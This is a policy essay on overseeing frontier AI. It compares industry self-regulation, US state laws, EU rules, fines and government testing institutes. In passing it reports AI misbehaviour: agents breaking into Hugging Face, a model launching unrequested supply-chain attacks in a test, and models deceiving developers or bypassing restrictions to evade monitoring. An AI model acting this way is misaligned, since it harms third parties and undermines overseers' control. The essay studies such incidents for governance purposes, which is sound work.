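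A later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, points out that a simple comparison would make Responsible Care look worse than it was if companies with the hardest clean-up problems chose to join. To correct for this, the study uses factors that should affect whether a company joins but not how much a given plant pollutes, such as the regulatory pressure on the company's other plants. It still finds no reduction in pollution across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants emitted 7 to 9 per cent more toxic air pollution per employee than comparable plants.

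Responsible Care may have done better at preventing accidents than at reducing routine pollution, and accidents are more like catastrophic AI risk. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) applied a similar method to 2,963 plants and found that membership made accidents less likely. From 2005 the programme also required third-party certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found that this had no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities, although accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest effect.

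The programme may also have weakened the companies' reason to watch each other. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one company's accident did more harm to other chemical companies after a major crisis in the industry, and less once the industry had its own oversight body. A company whose reputation suffers less from a rival's accident has less reason to insist that the rival improve.

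### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every new American airliner, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees had this authority, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people supervised them. Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused a flight-control program called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

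The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it properly. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development without fully explaining the change to the agency. The panel also saw signs that Boeing put undue pressure on its employees who were acting for the FAA.

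The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a 2012 simulator test, and judged the result catastrophic. It also found that some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, according to the report, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded reported undue pressure.

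The committee also blamed the FAA. After the first crash, the agency's staff estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not correct the fault. The FAA still allowed the aircraft to keep flying until the second crash.

The FAA had long delegated safety checks to manufacturers before the 737 MAX, and flying became much safer during that time. In 2020 Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and made it illegal for managers to interfere with their work. An agency that delegates its checks still needs enough experts of its own to notice when a company has left something out.

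### Auditors before and after Enron

Auditors check the accounts that listed companies present to investors. Until 2002 the American accounting profession mostly oversaw itself. The large firms reviewed one another's quality controls every three years, and the profession paid for a Public Oversight Board to supervise the reviews. The board could not punish a firm. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market, asked for a special review of auditors' independence, but in 2000 the profession refused to pay for it.

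The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its losses from investors. It had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million the year before, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Enron supposedly protected itself against losses through separate entities, but it had funded them almost entirely with its own shares. As Strine points out, this protection would disappear if Enron's share price fell, and the directors would have discovered this by asking how it worked. About a month after the bankruptcy, Andersen published a favourable review of its quality controls by its rival Deloitte.

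In July 2002 Congress replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The SEC appoints the board's five members, only two of whom may be accountants. A levy on listed companies funds most of the board's work. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least every three years. It can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

*The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and that they had done poorer work than those that stayed. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors in countries that admitted inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board with auditors in countries that did not. Those who could expect an inspection were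 more likely to warn that a client might fail. Public inspection also has weaknesses. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using stolen lists of the audits the board planned to inspect.

According to the oil spill commission, the SEC tried self-regulation again in 2004, when it let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Banks such as Bear Stearns badly misjudged the danger of a fall in house prices, and in 2008 the SEC's chairman ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

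### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". The main case they contrast with Responsible Care is INPO. Rees, who wrote the first in-depth study of INPO, said it had a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Four conditions seem to have helped INPO, and each of the other arrangements lacked at least two of them.

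| Industry | Credible public threat | Others suffer from one member's failure | Inspection with consequences | Bad performers leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The NRC could close a plant | Yes, severely | Grades affected premiums and careers | Managers lost their jobs |
| Chemicals in the 1990s | Pollution laws, but nobody enforced the codes | Yes, but less over time | None | No expulsions |
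| Boeing | The FAA could refuse approval but lacked information | Little, since a rival could win orders | Boeing's own staff did much of it | Too few manufacturers |
| Auditing before 2002 | The SEC seldom inspected | Little, until Enron | Rivals' reviews had few consequences | Rarely, before a scandal |
| Frontier AI in December 2026 | Weak at federal level | Partly | Outside evaluators can publish but not punish | Nobody can exclude a developer |

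Four cases are too few to show which condition matters most, and only INPO clearly succeeded. But in the other three, what went wrong matches the conditions that were missing.

A utility needs federal permission to run a reactor. The oil spill commission suggested that the government could similarly make access to offshore oil conditional on joining a safety institute. An American AI developer needs no federal licence to train a model, so the government has no such permission to withhold, and the White House Accord is voluntary.

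Utility executives cooperated after Three Mile Island because another accident might have closed all their plants. One of them told his peers that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee", a remark echoed in the title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*. AI companies face some of the same risk, since a disaster at one could lead to strict laws for all. But if customers abandon OpenAI after an accident, Anthropic and Google may gain them. Taylor and Wolak add that banks escaped a stronger backlash because many people thought the economy could not do without them, whereas the public can replace nuclear power with other electricity. If the economy comes to depend on AI companies in the same way, they will have less to fear from one another's accidents.

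The rewards for taking risks differ too. Nobody limits what an AI company can earn from releasing a model before its competitors, but regulators traditionally set the price of nuclear electricity, so a utility gained little by running an unsafe plant. Taylor and Wolak worry that open electricity markets have weakened this protection. A plant's running costs are about 15 dollars per megawatt-hour, but the price in Texas reached 3,000 dollars at times in 2011. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns almost 3 million dollars an hour above its running costs, which gives its owner a strong reason to postpone a repair.

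### Strict liability and protected safety teams

Strine, the former chief justice of Delaware, argues that new technologies have usually needed new regulation, and that AI's novelty is no reason to trust its developers instead. He points to companies that sold tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded petrol for profit. They never paid for all the harm, and their investors often kept their gains. He compares weak regulation to a football match with a weak referee, where even the cleanest players are committing fouls by the second half just to survive. His examples are all failures, so they do not show how often self-regulation fails. But INPO, the most successful private overseer, also had a public regulator behind it.

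Strine would at first make companies strictly liable for harm their AI causes, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. If a company could not pay, its investors would have to. This would help close the gap between what a company can lose and the harm it can cause. In the earlier example, however, investors would owe another $3 trillion, which a court could hardly collect from millions of shareholders. After the worst disasters, there might be no court. Strict liability is therefore more promising for accidents that a company and its investors can pay for.

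In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) proposes that AI companies give their own safety staff some of the protections that independent agencies have. Agencies such as the Federal Reserve can resist a president because their leaders have long terms and a president cannot dismiss them at will. The Federal Reserve also has its own income. OpenAI's safety staff had no such protection when Caputo wrote. The chief executive chose the members of the Safety Advisory Group, even though the board relied on the group for the information it needed to check him. Caputo wants the board to approve these appointments, protect the members from dismissal and give them dedicated funding that does not depend on the company's growth.

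The US Navy shows that a separate safety authority can work within one organisation. Between 1915 and 1963, it lost about one submarine every three years to causes other than combat. After the USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy created the SUBSAFE system. The manager responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule may choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and a third office enforces the safety rules. By the time of the oil spill commission's report, the Navy had lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarine.

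AI companies would find this separation harder to maintain than the Navy does, because they have investors who expect a return. Boeing's authorised employees felt pressure from their managers even though they had formal duties to the FAA. Caputo accepts that outside regulation would still be necessary even with protected safety teams.

### Few companies, fast change and no second attempt

The five or six leading AI developers can agree on rules more easily than the whole chemical industry could, but excluding one of them from the group would not stop it from building models. They also seem unlikely to inspect each other as the utilities did, because they compete for the same customers and researchers, while most utilities served different areas and had little to fear from a visitor. The official in charge of offshore drilling raised the same concern about an INPO for oil, because inspections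 might reveal confidential technology. Oil executives would also have wanted assurance that working together on safety would not expose them to antitrust suits. Public inspectors bound by law to secrecy could reduce the concern about confidentiality, and a narrow antitrust exemption could deal with the risk of suits.

INPO kept good inspectors by matching industry salaries. In 2010 it had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million. Utilities funded it based on how many reactors each owned. A similar body for AI would need far more money per inspector to compete with developers' salaries.

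Inspecting a nuclear plant every two years can be useful because plants change slowly, but AI models change too fast for that. An inspector who visited OpenAI in June 2026 and returned two years later would have missed the attack on Hugging Face, the release of the company's first Critical model and both pauses in its training. Inspectors of AI companies would have to be present almost continuously, as embedded evaluators are meant to be.

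The most serious difference from AI is that each of these industries improved its oversight after a disaster it could survive. The Three Mile Island accident destroyed a reactor but released little radiation, and the industry set up INPO within nine months. The attack on Hugging Face may be the closest equivalent in AI so far, because it was alarming and did limited damage. If people permanently lost control of a model in an accident, no one would be able to reform the industry afterwards.

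Overseers of AI therefore have to learn from near misses. Nuclear inspectors could count automatic shutdowns, which happened often enough to show whether a plant was getting safer. AI overseers could count how often a model bypasses its restrictions or runs without the monitoring its developer promised. But companies that watch their models more closely will find more of these events, so a rising count might at first mean better monitoring.

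## Laws that make company safety rules binding

An overseer can learn from near misses only if companies have to report them. Since 1 January 2026, California has required AI developers to report some incidents and banned large developers from breaking their own published safety rules. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Each law lets companies decide most of what goes into their safety frameworks.

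Legislators have practical reasons to start with laws that hold companies to their own safety rules. Legislators don't know enough to write a technical standard for models that change every few months, and the companies can hardly object to following rules they have already written. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a consensus on such laws is emerging, and Michigan and Massachusetts have similar bills.

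### OpenAI under California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. Its main duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than 500 million dollars in revenue in the previous calendar year. OpenAI earns many times that, but a well-funded start-up with no sales could train an equally capable model and be exempt from most of the duties. The start-up would still have to report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about risk, but only large developers can be fined.

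OpenAI must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased models. The statute doesn't specify any thresholds or safeguards. OpenAI may weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

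When OpenAI releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and how outsiders were involved. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. It doesn't have to publish a report for a model it never releases. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, OpenAI sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, this summary was the most likely way for the company to tell the state about the model's fault.

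The duty to report incidents is narrower than it sounds. A "critical safety incident" must fit one of four descriptions:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

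Nobody seems to have been physically hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the damage was presumably far below a billion dollars. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the attack only if it fitted the last description. Its lawyers could argue that the agents had not deceived the company, or that the attack did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. If a foreign government stole the weights of a frontier model, the developer would not have to tell California unless the theft injured someone.

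If the July attack did count, OpenAI had to report it within 15 days of discovering it on 20 July. The deadline was therefore 4 August, almost three weeks after Hugging Face told the public. When an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer has only 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must review them and may pass them to the legislature, other agencies or the federal government. The public cannot obtain them. From 2027, the office will report anonymised totals to the legislature each year, but there are so few large developers that totals concealing every company's identity cannot reveal much. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), argues that California's choices in carrying out the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.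 One of those choices is how broadly to interpret "materially increased catastrophic risk".

California also relies on employees to speak up, so SB 53 protects those who handle serious safety risks. A developer may not punish them for warning the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. If such an employee shows that her warning contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This rule does not cover warnings to outside evaluators, so it may not have protected the two OpenAI researchers who believe they lost their jobs over their contacts with evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account.

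OpenAI can incur a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or report what it should, misleads the public or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

Enforcement has barely begun. In February 2026 Fortune reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as being in its High category for cyberattacks, so the group argued that the company's framework required extra safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI answered that those safeguards were for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The most prominent government action is the California attorney general's pending suit against OpenAI over 80 alleged incidents.

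### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of California's SB 53, including its definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and a critical safety incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard because developers offer the same models everywhere, though Congress could still override them.

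| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Framework | Describes how the company "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" them | As in California |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
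| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Power to add reporting duties | No general power | Yes | No general power |
| Protection for safety staff who warn the state | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

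New York first passed a stronger law in 2025, which forbade developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports her complaint that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The complaint was fair, since nobody could have said in advance which risks were unreasonable. But the replacement, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, drops the ban and leaves the specifics to each company. The final law also has lower fines than the original proposal and omits the audits and staff protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes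 AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

New York's law still has two advantages over California's. The office that enforces it can require more reporting and publication without new legislation, and developers pay the office's costs. Developers must also file a statement with the office, naming their main owners and contacts, before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The Act gives the office no grounds for refusing a statement, so the requirement does not work as a licence. A developer that operates without filing risks a fine of $1,000 a day on top of any unpaid fees.

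Illinois's main addition is the audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls a significant step beyond the other two states. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the company may have no financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see whatever she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the company may forbid her to take notes or remove anything from its premises. She must assess the company's internal controls and describe any serious departures from the law's requirements. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of her report within 30 days of receiving it.

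Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The auditor mostly checks whether the company follows its own policies, as Fortune (2026) noted, so a company with weak policies could pass. Companies would also choose and pay their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat originally did. Even the state is entitled only to a redacted report.

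New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill introduced in May 2026, would correct some of these faults. The state could inspect the full report, and from 2029 developers could hire only state-accredited auditors. The auditor, not the company, would publish the summary. The auditor would also have to identify where a framework needs "additional clarity and detail" before anyone can properly assess compliance.

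### The European Union's stronger version

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, doesn't depend on what companies promise. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the American threshold, as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* points out, so the Act covers more models. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of such models to do four things:

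- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model adequately against theft and intrusion.

These duties are very general, so independent experts wrote a code of practice, published in July 2025, that sets out one way to meet them. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must give the Commission's AI Office its safety framework and, before releasing a model, a report justifying the release. The framework must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Shortly before the code was published, OpenAI had removed mass manipulation from the critical risks in its own framework. Signatories must also define levels of risk in terms of measurable capabilities and, with some exceptions, let independent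 outsiders evaluate the model. They still decide how much risk is acceptable, but they must defend that decision to the AI Office.

The code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The five-day rule covers theft of a model's weights even if nobody gets hurt, which none of the three state laws does.

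OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign at all. Meta must still meet the Act's duties and show in some other way that it does.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, though models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself, and restrict a model's sale or have the developer withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer its preliminary findings and a chance to reply. This takes time, so a fine in the first four months would have been surprising. The developer can challenge a fine in the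 EU's Court of Justice.

### How large the fines are

Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to 70 billion dollars. OpenAI did not confirm this. The figure projects recent sales over a whole year, so it may differ a lot from the turnover the Commission would base a fine on. For 2025, Sherwood News quoted OpenAI's finance chief giving an annualised figure of more than 20 billion dollars. The table uses these two figures as rough high and low cases.

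| Maximum fine | If revenue is $20 billion a year | If revenue is $70 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| California: $1 million per violation | 0.005%, or 26 minutes of revenue | 0.0014%, or 8 minutes |
| New York and Illinois: $3 million for a repeat violation | 0.015%, or 79 minutes | 0.0043%, or 23 minutes |
| European Union: 3% of turnover | $600 million, or 11 days | $2.1 billion, or 11 days |

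The European minimum of 15 million euros does not affect a company of this size, because it exceeds 3 per cent of turnover only when turnover is below 500 million euros.

A state can fine a company for several violations at once. But even if a court counted all 80 incidents alleged in California as separate violations of SB 53, the maximum fine would be 80 million dollars, which OpenAI would take in within about ten hours at the higher revenue. In the earlier example of a safety measure that leaves a company 3 billion dollars worse off, California would need to prove 3,000 violations for the fines to match that amount. A European fine of 2.1 billion dollars would equal 70 per cent of it if the company were certain to get caught. With a one in four chance of getting caught, the expected fine falls to 525 million dollars.

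In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill than SB 53, but the governor vetoed it. It would have required independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it would also have set fines at 10 to 30 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, or $100 million to $300 million if that computing power cost $1 billion. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened SB 53 too after the technology industry lobbied them.

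A developer that loses a case could face more than a fine. A lawsuit may reveal internal documents, and a finding that Anthropic had misled the public about its safety rules might help shareholders who wanted to sue the company too. These statutes offer little direct help to people injured by a model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations. California's law has no such clause, but the only private lawsuits it expressly allows are those by safety staff over retaliation.

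### Whether vague rules pay

The main objection to the state laws is that they punish companies for breaking their promises, and so favour companies that promise little. Suppose one developer promises to monitor every training run in which a model uses tools, another promises "appropriate" monitoring, and both fail to monitor the same kind of run. The attorney general can use the logs to show that the first developer violated its framework, but would need experts to argue about what was appropriate in a case against the second. The first developer's lawyers will probably recommend similarly vague wording at the next annual review.

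In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI may have been right about what it had meant to promise, but its defence relied partly on ambiguous wording it had written itself. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. If they treated safety frameworks the same way, vague wording would be a much less reliable defence.

A company can also try to keep its more specific promises from becoming legally binding by writing a separate document for compliance. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and described its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Mondaq reports that on the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI, which endorsed the bill, released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to fit the three state laws. If only the compliance documents are binding, Anthropic did not have to justify to California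 its decision in February 2026 to drop its unconditional safety promise. A court might not accept this division, because SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which also describes the voluntary policies.

The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed in 2025 scored poorly before any of the three laws was in force, so the laws did not originally cause the vagueness. Fines this small also give a company little reason to rewrite its promises, although its lawyers may worry more about giving injury plaintiffs evidence to use against it. If companies still wrote all the rules themselves, a fine of 3 per cent of turnover would make a precise promise much riskier for them than it is now. Larger fines therefore need to come with a minimum standard. The European Union has one, at least in outline, because a developer with a vague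 framework may still breach the duty to reduce systemic risks.

Supporters of the state laws reply that disclosure creates evidence and a base for stricter rules. It does create some evidence. If a company says it monitors its models appropriately but knows that it leaves many of them unmonitored, its statement may be misleading even if its framework is too vague to violate. The attorney general could then use internal records or an employee's warning to prove that the statement was misleading.

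The evidence companies publish under these laws is hard to compare. King and Lenox could compare Responsible Care's members with other chemical companies only because federal law made them all report their toxic emissions in the same way. Under SB 53, each developer summarises its own tests in its own terms, so nobody could make a similar comparison between OpenAI and Google. Illinois requires the summaries in a machine-readable format, which makes them easier to collect but not to compare.

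State laws passed since 2025 give some support to the claim that disclosure laws lead to stricter ones. Less than ten months after California's governor signed SB 53, New York had shortened the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and given an office power to ask for more disclosure, and Illinois had required audits. But the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 already included audits and the 72-hour deadline, so the later laws partly restore earlier proposals. None of the three states has set a capability threshold or required a particular safeguard.

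New York could make the next improvement without a new statute. From January 2027 its office can require every large developer to report the same few figures, such as how many training runs let a model use tools, how many of those runs someone monitored, how often a model got past a restriction and how long staff took to stop it. Developers would find it hard to answer vaguely, and the office could compare companies' answers.

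## How a government finds out what frontier models can do

New York's office can demand figures from developers but will have no way of its own to check them. A company cannot report a danger it has not noticed, and officials who have never tested a model will struggle to ask the right questions. The FAA had this problem with the 737 MAX because it relied on Boeing to explain the aircraft's software. A government needs to assess the risk itself if it is to write good rules for frontier AI or tell whether a company is following them.

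Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, explains why it is harder for a government to find out what AI can do than what most products can do. A regulator who doubts a carmaker can buy the car, take it apart and use ordinary physics to predict how it will behave. The private companies that develop frontier models keep their methods secret, outside researchers cannot reproduce the models, and nobody can yet predict what a larger model will be able to do. Scientists also disagree about the danger. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton think AI threatens humanity's existence, while Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, finds the idea ridiculous. Tests and incident reports can show a government which of the nearer dangers have already arrived, though they will not settle that dispute.

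### The British and American testing institutes

Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, sometimes before the public can use them. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The Biden administration set up the American institute at about the same time as Britain's. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026.

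The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

| | AISI (United Kingdom) | CAISI (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of the science and technology ministry; no statute of its own | Part of the Commerce Department; no statute of its own |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Very small; no permanent director since July 2026 |
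| Budget | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Published results | Still publishes, including on GPT-6 Astra | Had stopped publishing by August 2026 |

Neither institute can require companies to provide a model. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release, but Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that those agreements did not provide for public results or cover every frontier company. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to pre-release review in May 2026, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026).

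CAISI has had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of CAISI's parent institute now runs both. In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its evaluations. By then even OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, perhaps because the company would rather deal with one competent federal tester than with several states.

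The centre is also moving closer to the president. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would transfer to the White House. By November its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press. Critics fear that the administration will soften or withhold unwelcome findings, while others hope that the centre will gain influence and money. AISI is not independent of politicians either, since it belongs to a ministry that also wants to attract AI companies. But it publishes its findings, so outsiders can notice if they become suspiciously mild.

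### What AISI found out about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI gave its model Astra a Critical rating for cyberattacks, and AISI examined what the model would do without being asked. AISI gave an early version of Astra tasks in a simulated network, with OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks switched off. The Next Web reported that the model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs. Such an attack reaches its victim through a supplier or software that the victim trusts. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs.

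OpenAI's Critical rating mainly describes the damage someone could do with Astra, whereas AISI's figure of 29.2 per cent describes how often Astra began an attack that nobody wanted. That figure is not a forecast, because AISI used a simulation rather than the real internet, and customers use a version with the filters on. The comparison between the two models is more informative, because it suggests that the newer one exceeds its instructions over four times as often. AISI published the result on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model, although OpenAI may have heard it earlier.

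Rare misbehaviour takes far more runs to find than common misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of its runs, the chance that *n* independent runs all look harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 29.2 per cent, a tester needs nine runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. At 1 per cent she needs 299, and at one in 10,000 about 30,000. A single long task can take hours of expensive computing, so a testing institute's budget and its time with a model largely determine which dangers it can find.

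### Up to 30 days of access under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order seeks 30 days of government access to frontier models, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic's model Mythos, which the company had considered too dangerous for public release, partly inspired the earlier draft, but Trump declined to sign it in May. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, calls the signed order a fundamental shift from the administration's hands-off approach.

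The order, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a procedure with four steps:

1. Federal agencies build a classified set of tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks, and set a threshold.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building reaches the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
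3. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offers a week is also within the scheme. The order says that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or clearance for new models. If the NSA found something alarming on the last day, the order would give it no power to delay the release. The threshold also concerns only cyberattacks, so a model that could help design a new pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not meet it.

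The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, and the White House planned to discuss it with companies on 4 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report based on Axios, adds that the government will share its criteria only with developers and researchers who need them. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders cannot judge whether the tests are demanding.

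The order's plans for defence have produced at least one public result. ExecutiveGov reports that in June the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered civilian agencies to fix the riskiest flaws in their software first. The order also called for a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where government and industry would share and repair such flaws. But the Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for it.

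The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on developers for income because their contracts restrict outside work. The agencies would still make the final decision. The paper also recommends that the government's standards institute publish the qualifications for a trusted partner, because nobody can currently tell why one company gets early access and another doesn't.

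These changes would make errors easier to catch and would take a modest amount of extra time. The assessors would still not be fully independent, because the centres would work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The scheme would also still exclude biological weapons and developers that decline to take part.

### A register of models

A government that waits for developers to approach it may not know which models exist. In July 2023 Hadfield and two colleagues proposed that developers register their most advanced models with a national office before offering them in the country. A developer would disclose how much computing power and data it had used, where the data came from, what tests it had run and what it knew about the model's abilities and dangers. It would face penalties for incomplete or false entries but would not have to meet any safety standard.

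The threshold would have been just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. It was meant to cover whatever lay beyond the government's existing knowledge, not to mark where danger began, and it was expected to rise. Entries would have been confidential, like tax returns, while officials learned enough to decide whether further rules were necessary.

Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was on the register, much as employers check that a new hire is allowed to work in the country. This would give foreign developers a reason to register too, and the government could cut a model off from paying customers by suspending its registration.

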